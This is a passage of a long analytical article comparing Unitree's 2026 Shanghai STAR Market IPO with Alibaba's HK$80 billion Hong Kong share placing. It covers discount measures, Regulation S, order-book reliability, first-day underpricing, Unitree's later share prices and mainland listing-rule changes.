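All three are correct. New York closes 12 hours after Hong Kong in summer, and the ADSs ended Friday there about 5% below the Hong Kong close. The five-day average of $126.33 is higher still because the ADSs were more expensive earlier in the week. They must have averaged about $128 over the four days before Friday.

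The 3.6% discount is the best measure of the bargain buyers got because it compares the placing price with the last price at which Alibaba traded before the sale. WealthBriefingAsia used the same comparison. Nearly 60% of the gap between the Hong Kong close and the placing price had already opened up in New York on Friday, before Alibaba announced anything.

The 8.4% figure was the more natural comparison for Hong Kong shareholders, because HK$123 was the last price on their own exchange. But it includes both the discount and a fall that had already happened elsewhere. The 9.0% figure is mainly useful for checking that Alibaba complied with the exchange's rule.

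The buyers paid HK$3.0 billion less than market value for the 710 million shares based on the New York close, or HK$7.3 billion less based on the Hong Kong close. Alibaba has more than 19 billion shares, so the loss on each one was small. By the method used for Heron Pumps, the discount cost existing holders between HK$0.15 and HK$0.37 a share, or at most 0.3%.

### Why Americans couldn't take part

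Alibaba sold the shares under Regulation S, a set of US rules on sales of securities abroad. A company must register shares with the US regulator before offering them to American investors, unless an exemption applies. This requirement does not cover sales outside the United States (Code of Federal Regulations, 2012). Alibaba excluded Americans from the placing, so it did not have to register it.

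Under the current definitions in *§ 230.902 Definitions*, from eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations, a seller in an offshore sale must not make the offer to anyone in the United States. The buyer must also be abroad when placing the order, or the seller must reasonably believe so, though there are alternatives for trades on foreign exchanges. The regulation also defines "directed selling efforts" as attempts to stir up American demand, such as advertising the sale in a newspaper with a wide US circulation.

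An individual is a "US person" if they live in the United States, whatever their nationality, so an American citizen living in Hong Kong generally isn't one. The term also covers funds organised under US law and the New York branch of a foreign company.

However, if an American firm manages money for a foreign client and can choose the investments itself, the client's account does not count as a US person. The firm could therefore, in principle, buy Alibaba's new shares for a foreign pension fund but not for an American one. Reuters reported that American investors were not eligible, which is right about whose money could go into the placing, but American fund managers may still have made some of the decisions to buy.

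The restriction applied only to the placing, so Americans could still buy Alibaba's ADSs in New York. Buyers in the placing could resell their shares through the Hong Kong exchange, which Regulation S recognises as an offshore market, provided they knew of no arrangement to sell to someone in the United States. Some Regulation S sales restrict resale for 40 days or more to keep the shares from flowing back into the United States, according to *FAQs Regulation S*, but Alibaba mentioned no such period in its announcements.

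### Who ordered the shares, and who got them

Alibaba did not name the buyers in its announcements. Everything known about demand comes from anonymous sources close to the deal, and people involved in a share sale have an interest in making it look popular.

Three people told Wu and colleagues that $6 billion of the $28 billion of orders came from sovereign wealth funds, which invest a state's money, and long-only funds, which buy shares to hold and do not bet on falling prices. Two of them said these investors would get about 40% of "the book". They must have meant 40% of the shares sold, because 40% of the orders would be $11.2 billion, more than the whole deal.

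From these figures one can work out roughly how much of their orders each group received.

| Investors | Orders | Shares received | Part of orders filled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long-only and sovereign | $6 billion | About $4.1 billion | 68% |
| All others | $22 billion | About $6.1 billion | 28% |
| Total | $28 billion | $10.2 billion | 36% |

The banks favoured long-term investors, who placed 21% of the orders and got 40% of the shares. Companies usually like such shareholders because they are less likely to sell right away. But their $6 billion of orders would have paid for only 59% of the HK$80 billion issue.

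People close to the deal said that orders exceeded HK$200 billion and that sovereign and long-only funds got more than 40% of the shares, according to 华尔街见闻's *阿里配售获近3倍超额认购 主权和长线基金最终认购比例超40%*. The order total is consistent with the Reuters figure of $28 billion, or about HK$220 billion. 人民财讯 reported that the shares went mainly to sovereign funds and other long-term investors. If those investors got only slightly more than 40%, that report is wrong, because most of the shares went to other buyers.

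The sovereign funds came from Europe, Asia and the Middle East. The Reuters report in The Standard cites one anonymous source who named the Qatar Investment Authority, Norges (which manages Norway's oil fund) and Hillhouse (an Asian investment firm) as investors. This is fairly weak evidence, and none of the three had responded to Reuters' requests for comment. The report does not give the size of their purchases, so it isn't clear whether they were among the largest buyers.

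### What an order book proves

An order book is the banks' list of who wants shares, how many and on what terms. It can include mere indications of interest under the SFC's *G.N. 6932* (2021), the part of the Hong Kong regulator's conduct code that covers share sales like Alibaba's. An investor who wanted $100 million of Alibaba shares but expected to get only a third of its order might have ordered $300 million, and the book would show $200 million of demand that didn't exist.

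The SFC wrote these rules partly because it worried about "inflated or opaque demand" and misleading messages from banks about the state of their books, according to KPMG's *SFC consultation on bookbuilding and placing activities* (2021). Since August 2022, banks have had to take reasonable steps to check that orders are genuine. They must ask about an order that looks too large for the investor, try to remove duplicates, and show their own orders separately from those of their clients. These rules probably make the $28 billion figure more reliable than it would have been before, but banks still can't know from them how many shares a rich fund really wants.

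The strongest evidence of demand is that Alibaba received HK$80 billion. This evidence is slightly weaker because the banks had to buy any unsold shares, and the closing alone does not show how many, if any, they kept. But orders were 2.7 times the size of the deal, so the banks probably didn't need to keep many. If so, investors were willing to pay about $10.2 billion for new Alibaba shares at HK$112.70. The order book does not show how much they would have bought at HK$117 or HK$123, or how long they planned to hold the shares.

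### Why 2.7 times can't be compared with thousands

Asking for too many shares was much safer for institutional investors in Unitree's IPO than in Alibaba's placing, because the IPO rules gave every institution in the same class the same tiny fraction of its order. Alibaba's banks could choose how much each investor got, so a favoured fund might receive most of what it asked for. If it had ordered three times what it wanted, it could have ended up with far too many shares, bought at a price above the market price by Monday morning.

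Buyers could also expect a much smaller immediate profit from Alibaba's shares than from Unitree's. New STAR Market shares had been rising so much on their first day that funds wanted Unitree shares almost regardless of what they thought of the company. Alibaba's buyers got a 3.6% discount to the latest price, which is a much weaker reason to order shares without wanting to own them.

A hedge fund that ordered $100 million of Alibaba shares would have got $28 million worth if it received 28% of its order, the average for investors outside the favoured group. To get $28 million of Unitree shares at the institutions' success rate of 0.0334%, it would have had to order about $84 billion worth, or 300 times the maximum bid for one account.

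## Why did Unitree's shares jump and Alibaba's fall?

Unitree sold its shares for much less than other investors would pay, as did most companies that went public in mainland China in 2026. Only 7.44% of the company could trade at first, which probably pushed the price up further. Alibaba's shares already had a market price, and it sold new ones slightly below that. More than half of the August 24 fall in its Hong Kong shares had already happened in New York the Friday before. The rest was about as large as expected if investors thought the HK$80 billion would add nothing to Alibaba's value.

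### Unitree's first day

Unitree opened at 1,100 yuan on August 19, 629% above its offer price of 150.80 yuan. The shares soon fell below 900 yuan and closed at 845 yuan, 460.34% above the offer price, according to 莫 (2026), in *热财经丨宇树科技首日暴涨超4倍，为机器人板块立起估值“尺子”*. At that price, an investor who had won 500 shares in the IPO lottery had a paper profit of 347,100 yuan.

Many reports valued Unitree at $66 billion after its debut. Gordon, for example, gave this figure alongside the 460% gain, but the two are based on different share prices. TechNode's *Unitree debuts in Shanghai at a market value of about RMB445 billion* (2026) reported that the company was worth 444.9 billion yuan at the opening price, which is about $66 billion. At the closing price, its 404.5 million shares were worth 341.8 billion yuan, or $50 billion.

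Investors traded 23.16 billion yuan of Unitree shares that day, almost four times what the company had raised. According to 莫, 85.28% of the free float changed hands. That is about 25.7 million shares, so the average buyer paid roughly 903 yuan and had lost 6% by the close.

Most of the sellers must have been institutions. Mainland exchanges bar investors from selling shares on the day they buy them, so each share could change hands only once that day. The public had received 9.7 million shares in the lottery. Even if every winner sold, institutions must have sold the other 16 million shares traded, or 78% of those they were free to sell. Most of these institutions took a quick profit two weeks after filing research reports on what Unitree was worth.

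### How much more could Unitree have raised?

If Unitree had sold its 40.4 million new shares at 845 yuan each, it would have raised 34.2 billion yuan instead of 6.1 billion. The extra 28.1 billion yuan ($4.1 billion) is more than 16 times Unitree's 2025 revenue. At that price, it could have raised 6.1 billion yuan by selling only 7.2 million shares, which would have diluted existing shareholders much less.

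Unitree probably couldn't have sold all the shares at 845 yuan. The 23 billion yuan that buyers spent on the first day was real money, unlike the trillions in applications. But some of those buyers hoped to sell at a higher price within days, and fewer of them would have bought at an IPO price of 845 yuan. A more cautious estimate uses the lowest price of the following months, 404.03 yuan in October. At that price Unitree would have raised 16.3 billion yuan, still 10.2 billion more than it did.

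The people and companies that received shares in the IPO benefited instead. DeepSeek and the two fund managers controlled by its founder, Liang Wenfeng, together held about 1.19 million shares, according to 董 in *宇树科技上市首日高开630%，中一签赚近50w，市值超4400亿*. Their paper gain at the close was 827 million yuan, although DeepSeek can't sell its shares for three years.

CITIC Securities, which helped set the price, gained too. The shares that its subsidiary had to buy were worth 562 million yuan more at the close than it had paid, a gain of about four times CITIC's underwriting fee. The rule requiring this purchase discourages sponsors from pricing an IPO too high, but it also gives them a reason to price it too low. That incentive is fairly large, although the subsidiary must hold its shares for two years and there is no evidence that CITIC acted on it.

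### Why was the offer price so low?

When a new share closes its first day far above the offer price, economists say the company underpriced its IPO. They are assuming that the closing price is about right, but a large first-day gain can also mean that buyers on the exchange paid too much. Unitree's offer price was probably too low and its first-day closing price too high.

Underpricing was normal in mainland China in 2026. New shares listed there by mid-August had risen by an average of 276% on their first day, according to *A股人形机器人第一股宇树科技中签结果公布*. The average on the STAR Market, where Unitree listed, was 466%. Unitree's gain was slightly below that, so very little of it needs an explanation specific to the company.

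Gordon writes that regulators in mainland China try to keep IPO valuations low across the market so that retail investors don't lose money if a new share disappoints. But the formal price ceiling can't have caused much of Unitree's jump on its own. If Unitree had priced its shares at the ceiling of 152.15 yuan, they would still have gained 455% on the first day.

The rule against high bids probably did more to keep the price down. It led institutions to base their bids on guesses about what others would bid, regardless of what they thought the shares were worth, and those guesses set the ceiling.

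### Why did buyers then pay 845 yuan?

New STAR Market shares have no daily price limit for their first five trading days. After that, they can rise or fall by at most 20% a day. If the limit had applied from the start, Unitree could have reached only 180.96 yuan on August 19 and would have needed ten trading days of maximum gains to pass 845 yuan. The lack of a limit explains why the jump took minutes instead of two weeks, but not why investors were willing to pay that much.

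The small free float is a better explanation. Suppose only 74 of the 1,000 shares in a company called Heron Pumps can trade after its IPO. Eighty people would each pay 50 yuan for one share, while everyone else, including the founders, thinks a share is worth 12 yuan. The 74 shares trade at 50 yuan, so newspapers report that Heron is worth 50,000 yuan. If the founders were free to sell, the price would fall towards 12 yuan once those 80 people had their shares.

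Unitree's 30.1 million tradable shares were worth 25 billion yuan at the close, and their price was used to value the whole company at 342 billion yuan. Most of the people who knew Unitree best, such as its founder, employees and early investors, could not sell their shares.

Analysts cited in Caixin Global's *Unitree Shares Slide as Investors Reassess Humanoid Robot Valuations* (2026) blamed both the first-day frenzy and the later slide on this tiny float, which they thought had encouraged blind speculation by retail investors. But the memory-chip maker CXMT raised more than $8.6 billion in its July IPO, over nine times as much as Unitree, and its shares still rose 466% on their first day, according to Chan's *China’s AI-fueled IPO boom hits $54 billion this year* (2026). Buyers needed far more money to push up CXMT's price, so although a shortage of shares can make a jump larger, a new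 share evidently doesn't need to be as scarce as Unitree's to rise this much.

Retail investors probably did most of the buying. Chan describes them as driving much of the trading in Shanghai, and the institutions that took part in the IPO were mostly selling. But other institutions could have bought on the first day, and the published trading totals don't separate retail from institutional trades.

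### Was it about robots?

Ruiying Zhao, an analyst at S&P Global Market Intelligence, told Chan that investors' appetite for AI and robotics was driving the boom in Chinese IPOs. Unitree had also given them a reason for excitement two days before trading began, when it presented a humanoid robot called Superman. According to 董, the robot could jump two metres from a standing start and run at 12.66 metres per second, both better than any human has managed.

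UBTech, another robot maker, fell 10.6% in Hong Kong on the day Unitree's shares jumped, according to China Money Network's *Unitree, Chinese Humanoid Robot Maker, Sees 629% Surge in Shanghai Debut* (2026). That fall is hard to reconcile with a sudden rise in the expected profits of the whole industry, which should have lifted other robot makers too. But UBTech is only one company, and some investors may have sold it because they could finally buy Unitree.

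The comparison with other new shares is stronger evidence. *鲸算π丨宇树科技上市满月，市值蒸发超2300亿元* (董 and 任, 2026) compares the 15 companies that went public in mainland China in August and had traded for at least 20 days. Unitree had the third-largest first-day gain, behind 超纯应材 (662%) and 频准激光 (516%). After 20 trading days, all 15 were below their first closing price, most by 20% to 40%. Unitree was down 44%, the second-largest fall.

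Most of Unitree's jump and part of its slide were therefore ordinary for a new Chinese share. Optimism about robots probably explains why so many people applied for shares and why the price opened as high as 1,100 yuan. It may also explain why the price stayed well above the 150.80 yuan offer price, at 2.7 times that level even at the October low.

### Unitree's shares from August to December

| Date | Price | Event |
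| --- | --- | --- |
| August 19 | 845.00 yuan | First close |
| August 24 | 603.08 yuan | Close; other robot shares also fall |
| September 18 | 514.98 yuan | Close after one month of trading |
| October 15 | 404.03 yuan | Lowest price |
| October 28 | 695.50 yuan | Close, just before third-quarter results |
| October 29 | 662.39 yuan | Close, after the results |
| November 10 | Above 800 yuan | High during the day, after news about AI models for robots |
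| November 23 | 708.00 yuan | Close, up by the 20% daily limit |
| December 1 | About 746 yuan | Close, after China announces export controls |

Unitree's shares fell on each of the five trading days after the debut. The largest drop, 18.7%, came on August 20, according to 金融界's *尾盘突袭拉升！连跌5日的宇树科技终于涨近 4% 人形机器人板块集体掀涨停潮* (2026). That day Wang Xingxing, Unitree's founder, who owned about 31% of the company, told the World Robot Conference in Beijing that robots were not yet efficient or versatile enough for factories. Investors took this as an attempt to cool the share price, according to 金融界's *宇树科技重挫逾10%股价回撤超44%，市值跌破2500亿元* (2026).

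AI shares had also been falling since July. Mainland semiconductor shares had lost about 30% from their peak, partly because investors doubted that American technology companies would earn back what they were spending on AI. On August 24, when Unitree closed 10.3% lower, several other robot companies fell by 5% or more. Liao and Hu (2026) calculated in *China's Unitree Loses Nearly USD15 Billion in Market Cap* that Unitree had by then lost nearly 100 billion yuan of market value in four trading days. By August 28 its shares were more than 40% below their first-day peak of 1,100 yuan.

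The shares kept falling through September, but more slowly. On October 9, they closed at 432 yuan, according to Google Finance, and only 1.9 million traded. Those trades were worth roughly 0.8 billion yuan, compared with the company's market value of 175 billion yuan.

The price then rose 72% in nine trading days, from October 16 to 28, adding about 118 billion yuan to Unitree's market value. *股价反弹超70%，宇树科技，上市后首份业绩出炉* (证券时报, 2026) reports that the company published repeated warnings about the unusual movement. Unitree pointed out that its price-to-earnings ratio had reached 465, against an industry average of 39. *股价反弹超60%，宇树能否撑起增长预期？* (张, 2026) attributes most of the rebound to the small free float, which lets a modest amount of money move the price a lot.

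This convincingly explains the size of the rebound, but the float was just as small during the decline, so it can't explain why the price turned in mid-October. The third-quarter results don't explain the turn either. Unitree announced on October 28 that profit had fallen 17% from a year earlier although revenue had grown 70%, and the shares lost 4.8% the next day.

Unitree's shares rose again in November, passing 800 yuan during trading on November 10. 胡 (2026), in *宇树科技股价一度冲高到A股第三，多重催化点燃人形机器人板块*, connected this to several recent news stories. Anthropic, an American AI company, had just released Claude Fable 5.2, which was better at controlling robots. Apple's researchers had tested a control system for humanoids on Unitree's G1 robot, and it completed 91% of single tasks in places it had not mapped beforehand. Both developments could plausibly help a company known for its hardware that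 needs better software. But Unitree's shares had already risen on November 9, before Anthropic's release, so the release can't have started the rally.

The gains did not last either. The shares rose by the daily limit on November 23 to close at 708 yuan, according to 东方财富网's *人形机器人板块大涨，宇树科技涨停，股价重回700元上方* (2026), so they must have closed at about 590 yuan the trading day before. A week later they were back above 800 yuan. On November 30 they rose by almost 10% but lost nearly all of that gain in the afternoon, 东方财富网's *宇树科技差0.03元翻绿！股价午后快速回落* (2026) reported. At that day's peak, they were above their first-day close of 845 yuan.

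That evening, China announced that exporters of some high-performance legged robots would need licences from December 29. Unitree's shares fell more than 9% the next morning (林, 2026, *人形机器人第一股跌幅一度超9% 大跌事出有因？*) and closed 8% lower. Unitree had earned 44% of its main business revenue abroad in 2025, so investors had reason to worry. However, the controls on complete robots mostly cover powerful four-legged machines and exclude ordinary humanoids. Morgan Stanley estimated that industrial four-legged robots would bring in about 10% of Unitree's 2026 revenue. An 8% fall in the whole company's value seems large for a licence requirement on part of that revenue, unless investors feared stricter rules later.

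At about 746 yuan, an investor who had kept shares from the IPO had almost five times the original money, while the average first-day buyer had lost 17%. Unitree's long-term prospects are unlikely to have halved between August and October and then nearly doubled by the end of November, so the later prices are a poor guide to how much it underpriced its shares. Underpricing accounts for only about a third of the first-day gain if measured at the October low, but almost all of it if measured on November 30.

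### Alibaba's Monday

Alibaba's Hong Kong shares closed at about HK$123 on Friday, August 21. After the weekend placing at HK$112.70, they fell by as much as 10.5% on Monday. They were at HK$111.30 at 11:40 a.m., according to Yicai Global's *China’s Alibaba Plunges After Unveiling USD10.2 Billion Share Placement Plan* (2026), and at HK$111.00 at midday. At the midday price, investors in the placing had lost HK$1.2 billion on paper before they had paid for their shares. Caixin put the fall for the day at 8.5%, which implies a price of about HK$112.60, almost the same as the placing price.

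Alibaba's Hong Kong shares would probably have opened about 5% lower on Monday even without the placing, because its New York shares had closed on Friday at the equivalent of HK$116.95.

| Part of Monday's fall | HK$ per share |
| --- | --- |
| Catching up with New York's Friday close | 6.1 |
| Selling new shares below the New York price | 0.2 |
| Everything else | 4.2 |
| Total | 10.5 |

It isn't clear why the ADSs fell on Friday. Word of the deal may have leaked during market sounding, in which case some of the first HK$6.1 of the fall was a reaction to the deal. But Alibaba had also reported a 75% drop in quarterly profit that week, and AI shares were weak.

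### How much was dilution?

Wu and colleagues reported that investors were focused on dilution and on whether Alibaba can turn the money into a profitable AI business. Yicai Global noted that share prices often fall after a placing because the new shares dilute existing holders. Dilution can mean two things here, and only one could have moved the price much.

In the narrow sense, the discount on the new shares costs existing holders money. If 96.43% of the enlarged company was worth HK$123 a share and the other 3.57% brought in HK$112.70 a share, the average was:

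0.9643 × 123 + 0.0357 × 112.70 = HK$122.63

That is only 0.3% below the Hong Kong close. The loss from the New York close is even smaller, at HK$0.2, as the table shows. The discount therefore explains almost none of Monday's fall.

The calculation assumes that investors value the HK$80 billion Alibaba raised at HK$80 billion, but they may not. When Heron Pumps placed 40 shares for 720 yuan, its share price should have slipped from 20 yuan to 19.92. If investors think Heron will spend the money on a useless factory, they will value the company at the same 20,000 yuan as before, so each of the 1,040 shares will be worth only 19.23 yuan.

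Alibaba's price moved almost exactly like this. Its existing shares were worth about HK$2.24 trillion at the New York close. On Monday, the company was worth about the same with the new shares included, although it was about to receive HK$80 billion in cash. So investors worried about dilution and those worried about execution were probably worried about the same thing.

The match is too close to take literally. The placing price also pulls the market price towards it, because few people will pay HK$117 for a share that large funds have just bought for HK$112.70 and can sell on Wednesday. Other AI and robot shares fell on Monday too, and some of the remaining HK$4.2 may have been unrelated to the placing. Investors may also have suspected that Alibaba sold shares because its managers thought the price was high. Still, investors clearly didn't treat the new money as good news.

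### The sceptic and the optimist

Yang Tingwu, vice general manager of the asset manager Tongheng Investment, was the most pessimistic of the people Wu and colleagues quoted. "Alibaba's DNA is in e-commerce, not advanced tech," he said, and he expected competitors to outmanoeuvre the company however much it invested in AI hardware. If he is right, Alibaba will create much less than HK$80 billion of value from the HK$80 billion, and the fall in its shares was justified. But a company's origins are weak evidence of what it can do now, and Alibaba already has a cloud business and the Qwen models.

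Winston Ma, an adjunct law professor at New York University who once headed the North American office of China's sovereign wealth fund, viewed the placing more favourably. He said it proved that American and Chinese technology giants were following the same strategy, since Alphabet and Intel had also sold large amounts of new shares in 2026. He also thought that sovereign investors had learned to keep political friction between the two countries out of their investment decisions, and were more comfortable with Chinese cloud computing and AI models than with restricted chips.

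Ma's comments help explain why the placing found buyers, but not why the share price fell. A sovereign fund willing to buy Alibaba shares at HK$112.70 may not be willing to pay HK$123. His argument about strategy is less reassuring than it sounds, because American companies could be spending too much on AI as well.

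## Why did Unitree use Shanghai and Alibaba Hong Kong?

Unitree had no listed shares, so it had to hold an IPO, and Shanghai probably offered a higher price than Hong Kong. Alibaba's shares already traded in Hong Kong and New York but not on the mainland. It could sell new shares in Hong Kong over a weekend, whereas selling in Shanghai would have required a new IPO. The choice of market also affected who could invest. Foreign funds could buy only tiny amounts of Unitree's shares at the offer price, while Alibaba sold to large investors from almost anywhere except the United States.

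### The two markets compared

| | STAR Market, Shanghai | Hong Kong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who can buy | Mainland investors, and foreigners through special channels | Investors from most countries, and mainlanders through a special channel |
| Who approves an IPO | The exchange, then the CSRC | The exchange, unless the SFC objects; mainland companies also file with the CSRC |
| How an IPO gets its price | Institutions bid, and the company compares its price with a ceiling | The company and its banks agree on a price after taking orders |
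| How institutions get shares | Everyone in a class gets the same fraction of its order | The banks largely decide |
| What a listed company needs to sell more shares | Usually a shareholder vote, an exchange review and CSRC registration | A board decision, if the general mandate is large enough |

A listed company can raise money much faster in Hong Kong than on the mainland. On the mainland, even a share sale to a few selected investors usually takes months, and the buyers normally can't sell their shares for another six months.

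Chinese regulators are trying to speed this up. On February 9 the three mainland exchanges announced that unprofitable technology companies could raise more money six months after their IPOs, according to Trivium China's *China’s stock markets ease funding rules for tech startups* (2026). In June the CSRC promised to introduce shelf issuance, which lets a company register once and then sell shares in several batches, according to 财联社's *证监会实质举措推动科技革命，三类企业受益* (2026). The CSRC was still revising the rules on September 10, when its vice-chairman, Li Chao, held a press conference covered by 华尔街见闻.

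### Why Unitree chose Shanghai

The Shanghai offer price valued Unitree at about 36 times its 2025 revenue, compared with 19 times for UBTech and 20 for Dobot in Hong Kong. Selling a tenth of the company raised 6.1 billion yuan. At UBTech's multiple, it would have raised 3.3 billion, less than the 4.2 billion Unitree wanted. Hong Kong investors might have paid a higher multiple for Unitree because it was profitable, but matching the Shanghai price would have required nearly double UBTech's.

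High valuations are normal on the STAR Market. On August 21, companies in its main index, the STAR 50, traded at 102 times their previous year's profits, compared with 17 times for the Shanghai Composite, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange's weekly figures. Some of the gap must come from young companies with small profits. Capital controls probably contribute too, since they keep most mainland savings in the mainland.

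Hong Kong's one advantage would have been that its rules don't make a company throw out the highest bids, so Unitree might have priced its shares closer to what buyers were willing to pay. That could have been worth billions of yuan, but only if investors in Hong Kong had been as keen as those in Shanghai.

It is less clear that Shanghai was faster. Howie Farn, a partner at the law firm Freshfields, told Chan that an overseas listing typically takes longer than an IPO in China. Chinese regulators count Hong Kong as overseas, though Farn may have been thinking mainly of New York. KPMG's *Chinese Mainland and Hong Kong IPO Markets* (2026) gives figures for both queues in late June:

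| | Waiting on June 26 | IPOs in the first half of 2026 | Waiting companies per IPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| STAR Market | 57 | 11 | 5.2 |
| Hong Kong, public applications only | 443 | 85 | 5.2 |

At those rates, either queue would have taken about two and a half years to clear. A company that wanted to list quickly therefore had no reason to prefer Shanghai unless it expected to get ahead of others in the queue, as Unitree did.

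Unitree can still list in Hong Kong later. In the first half of 2026, 24 companies with A-shares listed there and raised HK$121.7 billion, 58% of all IPO money raised in the city, according to KPMG. Chan says many Chinese companies list in both mainland China and Hong Kong because China limits foreign buying on mainland exchanges.

### Could foreigners buy Unitree's shares?

A fund in London can't buy A-shares as easily as it can buy Alibaba's Hong Kong shares. The two main ways are to get a licence from the CSRC as a qualified foreign investor or to use Stock Connect, which lets investors in Hong Kong buy certain mainland shares through their usual brokers and lets mainland investors buy certain Hong Kong shares. Either way, a single foreign investor may own at most 10% of a mainland company, and all foreign investors together at most 30%.

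Qualified foreign investors could bid in Unitree's price inquiry, so some foreigners could buy at 150.80 yuan. But they generally had to hold a lot of Shanghai-listed shares already, and they got no more shares than anyone else in their class. An account that applied for the maximum of 12.5 million shares received about 4,200, worth 630,000 yuan ($93,000), which is too little to matter to a large fund.

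Foreign investors couldn't use Stock Connect to buy at the offer price because it doesn't cover IPOs. It was also of little use right after the listing, because a new mainland share normally has to wait for a periodic review before joining the list of eligible shares, and only professional institutions can trade STAR Market shares through the link. Qualified foreign investors could buy on the exchange from August 19, at several times the offer price. Other foreign funds probably had to wait, or find a bank that would buy the shares and pass on the gains and losses under a contract.

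FinanceAsia asked whether the A-share market can widen its investor base. Unitree's IPO did little to bring in foreign investors. All the strategic investors were Chinese institutions or Unitree's own staff, and any foreign funds in the institutional tranche were probably already in the market.

Foreigners do trade a lot of other mainland shares. In the week of Unitree's debut, investors traded 696 billion yuan of Shanghai shares through Stock Connect, according to the exchange's figures. Total trading in Shanghai shares was 5.37 trillion yuan. Stock Connect totals usually count purchases and sales separately, in which case these investors did about 6.5% of all buying and selling. But a few computer-driven funds can trade a lot while owning little, so this percentage doesn't show how much of the market these investors own.

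The CSRC evidently wants more foreign money. In a speech on September 10, Li promised to improve both the qualified-investor scheme and Stock Connect, but gave no details or date. Li also said the CSRC would try to make A-shares the first choice for good Chinese companies seeking a listing. If more of them choose the mainland, foreign investors will have to use the scheme or Stock Connect more often, or wait for a second listing in Hong Kong.

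### Why did approval take only 73 days?

Unitree's STAR Market IPO was very quick, at 73 days. DealStreetAsia's *When will the music stop for China’s AI listing boom?* (2026) calls it the board's fastest to date, but that can't be right for the board's whole history, because the chipmaker SMIC got committee approval in 19 days in 2020.

One likely reason is preliminary review, a pilot scheme in which the exchange privately examines a draft application so that regulators can raise their main questions before the company formally applies. The scheme is reserved for strategically important companies, according to the Thai newspaper Thairath, which describes how the memory-chip maker CXMT used it. The official count of days starts only when the exchange accepts the formal application, so it leaves out the preliminary review and makes the process look faster than it was.

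Unitree was an obvious candidate for the scheme. In November 2025 it finished its compulsory pre-IPO tutoring, in which an investment bank prepares a company to be listed. The exchange accepted its application four months later. That gap left plenty of time for a private review, but it is only circumstantial evidence that one took place.

Unitree was also easier to approve than many technology companies because it was profitable, its revenue was growing quickly, and it worked in an industry the government wanted to promote. Barclays analysts quoted in Free Malaysia Today's *China’s robotics firms line up IPOs to pitch next phase of AI* attribute China's lead in robots to a "decade-long, state-guided push". According to KPMG, vetting was also getting faster for mainland IPOs in general.

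New STAR Market rules that support robotics came too late to help Unitree win approval, though DealStreetAsia gives them part of the credit. The Shanghai exchange's committee approved Unitree on June 1, and the exchange proposed the rules on June 17.

### What changed in the listing rules?

Most of the important changes in 2026 came in June, and August brought mainly promises and drafts. None of them explains Unitree's approval.

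| Date | Change or announcement | Unitree's IPO at that point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June 17 | Shanghai opens an easier listing route to developers of large AI models, and proposes adding robots to its list of favoured industries | Committee approval on June 1 |
| July 2 | | CSRC registration |
| July 23 | Shanghai's plans for technology funds and pre-profit listings appear in the press | Registered |
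| August 3 | CSRC chairman promises smoother filing for Hong Kong listings | Meeting institutions |
| August 5 | Draft guidance for IPO sponsors appears in the press | Price inquiry |
| September 10 | CSRC promises better access for foreign investors | Trading |

The June change concerned the STAR Market's fifth listing standard, one of several entry tests. A company using it needs an expected market value of at least 4 billion yuan but no minimum revenue or profit. Since 2019 it had mostly served drug developers, and no company gained entry under it for about two years after June 2023, according to 财联社. Global Times' *China's top securities regulator to expand support for IPOs in AI field* (2026) reported that Wu Qing, the CSRC's chairman, announced at a Shanghai forum that AI developers could now use the standard.

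The exchange published the detailed test the same evening. A developer must have a clear technical lead, a large potential market and any government approvals it needs. It must also have released at least one large model already in wide use, according to the China Securities Journal. General and single-industry models both qualify. *Shanghai clarifies IPO path for cash-hungry AI labs racing against US* (Shen, 2026) describes the rules as a route for AI companies whose revenue is still small.

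Unitree already had revenue and a profit, so it didn't need this route and qualified under a different test. A proposal to add robots to the list of favoured industries was still a draft open for comment on June 17, so Unitree evidently didn't need that change either.

In July Shanghai announced funds for "choke point" technologies, for which China depends on foreign suppliers (Nurmamat, 2026, *Shanghai to launch ‘choke point’ tech funds, relax some pre-profit listing rules*). This was a city programme, and its plans for listing companies before they make a profit continued the June policy.

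On August 3 Wu said in Hong Kong that the CSRC would make its filing process for overseas listings more standardised and transparent, and would support eligible mainland companies that wanted to list in Hong Kong (每经网, *吴清：积极支持符合条件的内地企业在香港上市*, 2026). He did not announce a new rule. Two days later 上海证券报's *中证协拟系统性修订IPO保荐尽调规则* (2026) reported that the securities industry's association wanted sponsors to check companies more thoroughly before an IPO. The association had sent its members a draft with new guides for engineering, internet, consumer and medical companies and asked for comments by August 25.

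ModelBest, a Beijing company that makes AI models small enough to run on phones and other devices, began its pre-IPO tutoring in August. It could become the first large-model developer to use the new route, according to Caixin's *ModelBest Begins Pre-IPO Tutoring as On-Device AI Competition Heats Up* (2026). So the June rules began to attract companies that summer, but a company that has only started tutoring is still far from raising money.

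The day after Unitree's approval, the state-run China Securities Journal warned in an editorial that robot companies' valuations might be higher than their businesses justified, according to Free Malaysia Today. By late August there were rumours that the exchanges had become stricter with unprofitable companies. Several bankers denied this in Yicai Global's *Investment Bankers Deny Rumors of Tighter IPO Scrutiny for Unprofitable Firms* (2026). One said more companies were bound to fall short because more were applying. But ChinaTechNews' *Top Tech News Today, September 9, 2026* (2026) said that Beijing had "quietly tightened the IPO gate" for humanoid robots.

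These reports don't necessarily conflict. Regulators can keep the rules unchanged and still question companies in a crowded industry more closely, especially after Unitree's shares jumped 460% and then fell. Bankers with IPOs to sell also have a reason to deny that approvals are getting harder.

### Was Beijing reacting to Anthropic's Mythos?

Mythos is a powerful AI model from the American company Anthropic. *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) reported in early August that China privately feared the model, which it could not access. ByteDance, TikTok's owner, was reportedly developing a rival, according to Semafor's *China's AI ecosystem gears up to challenge US* (2026).

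The plan to ease the listing rules came well before Anthropic announced Mythos. Wu announced in June 2025 that the fifth standard would extend to AI, and the June 2026 rules filled in the details.

Broader competition with the United States is a more convincing motive. The Standard's *China to support IPOs by future industry startups large model companies* linked the June measures to that rivalry and noted that SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic were turning to Wall Street for very large IPOs. Mythos may have made Chinese officials more eager to fund domestic AI companies, but there is no good evidence that it changed any listing rule.

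### Why Alibaba sold in Hong Kong

Alibaba gave no reason for its choice of market in the pricing announcement. Shanghai was impractical because Alibaba has no A-shares. A Cayman Islands company like Alibaba can list on the mainland, as SMIC did, but only through an IPO. In June the CSRC said it would support mainland listings by Hong Kong-listed companies, and the AI developers MiniMax and Zhipu had already started preparing for theirs. Alibaba could do the same later, but a mainland IPO would not have raised money that August.

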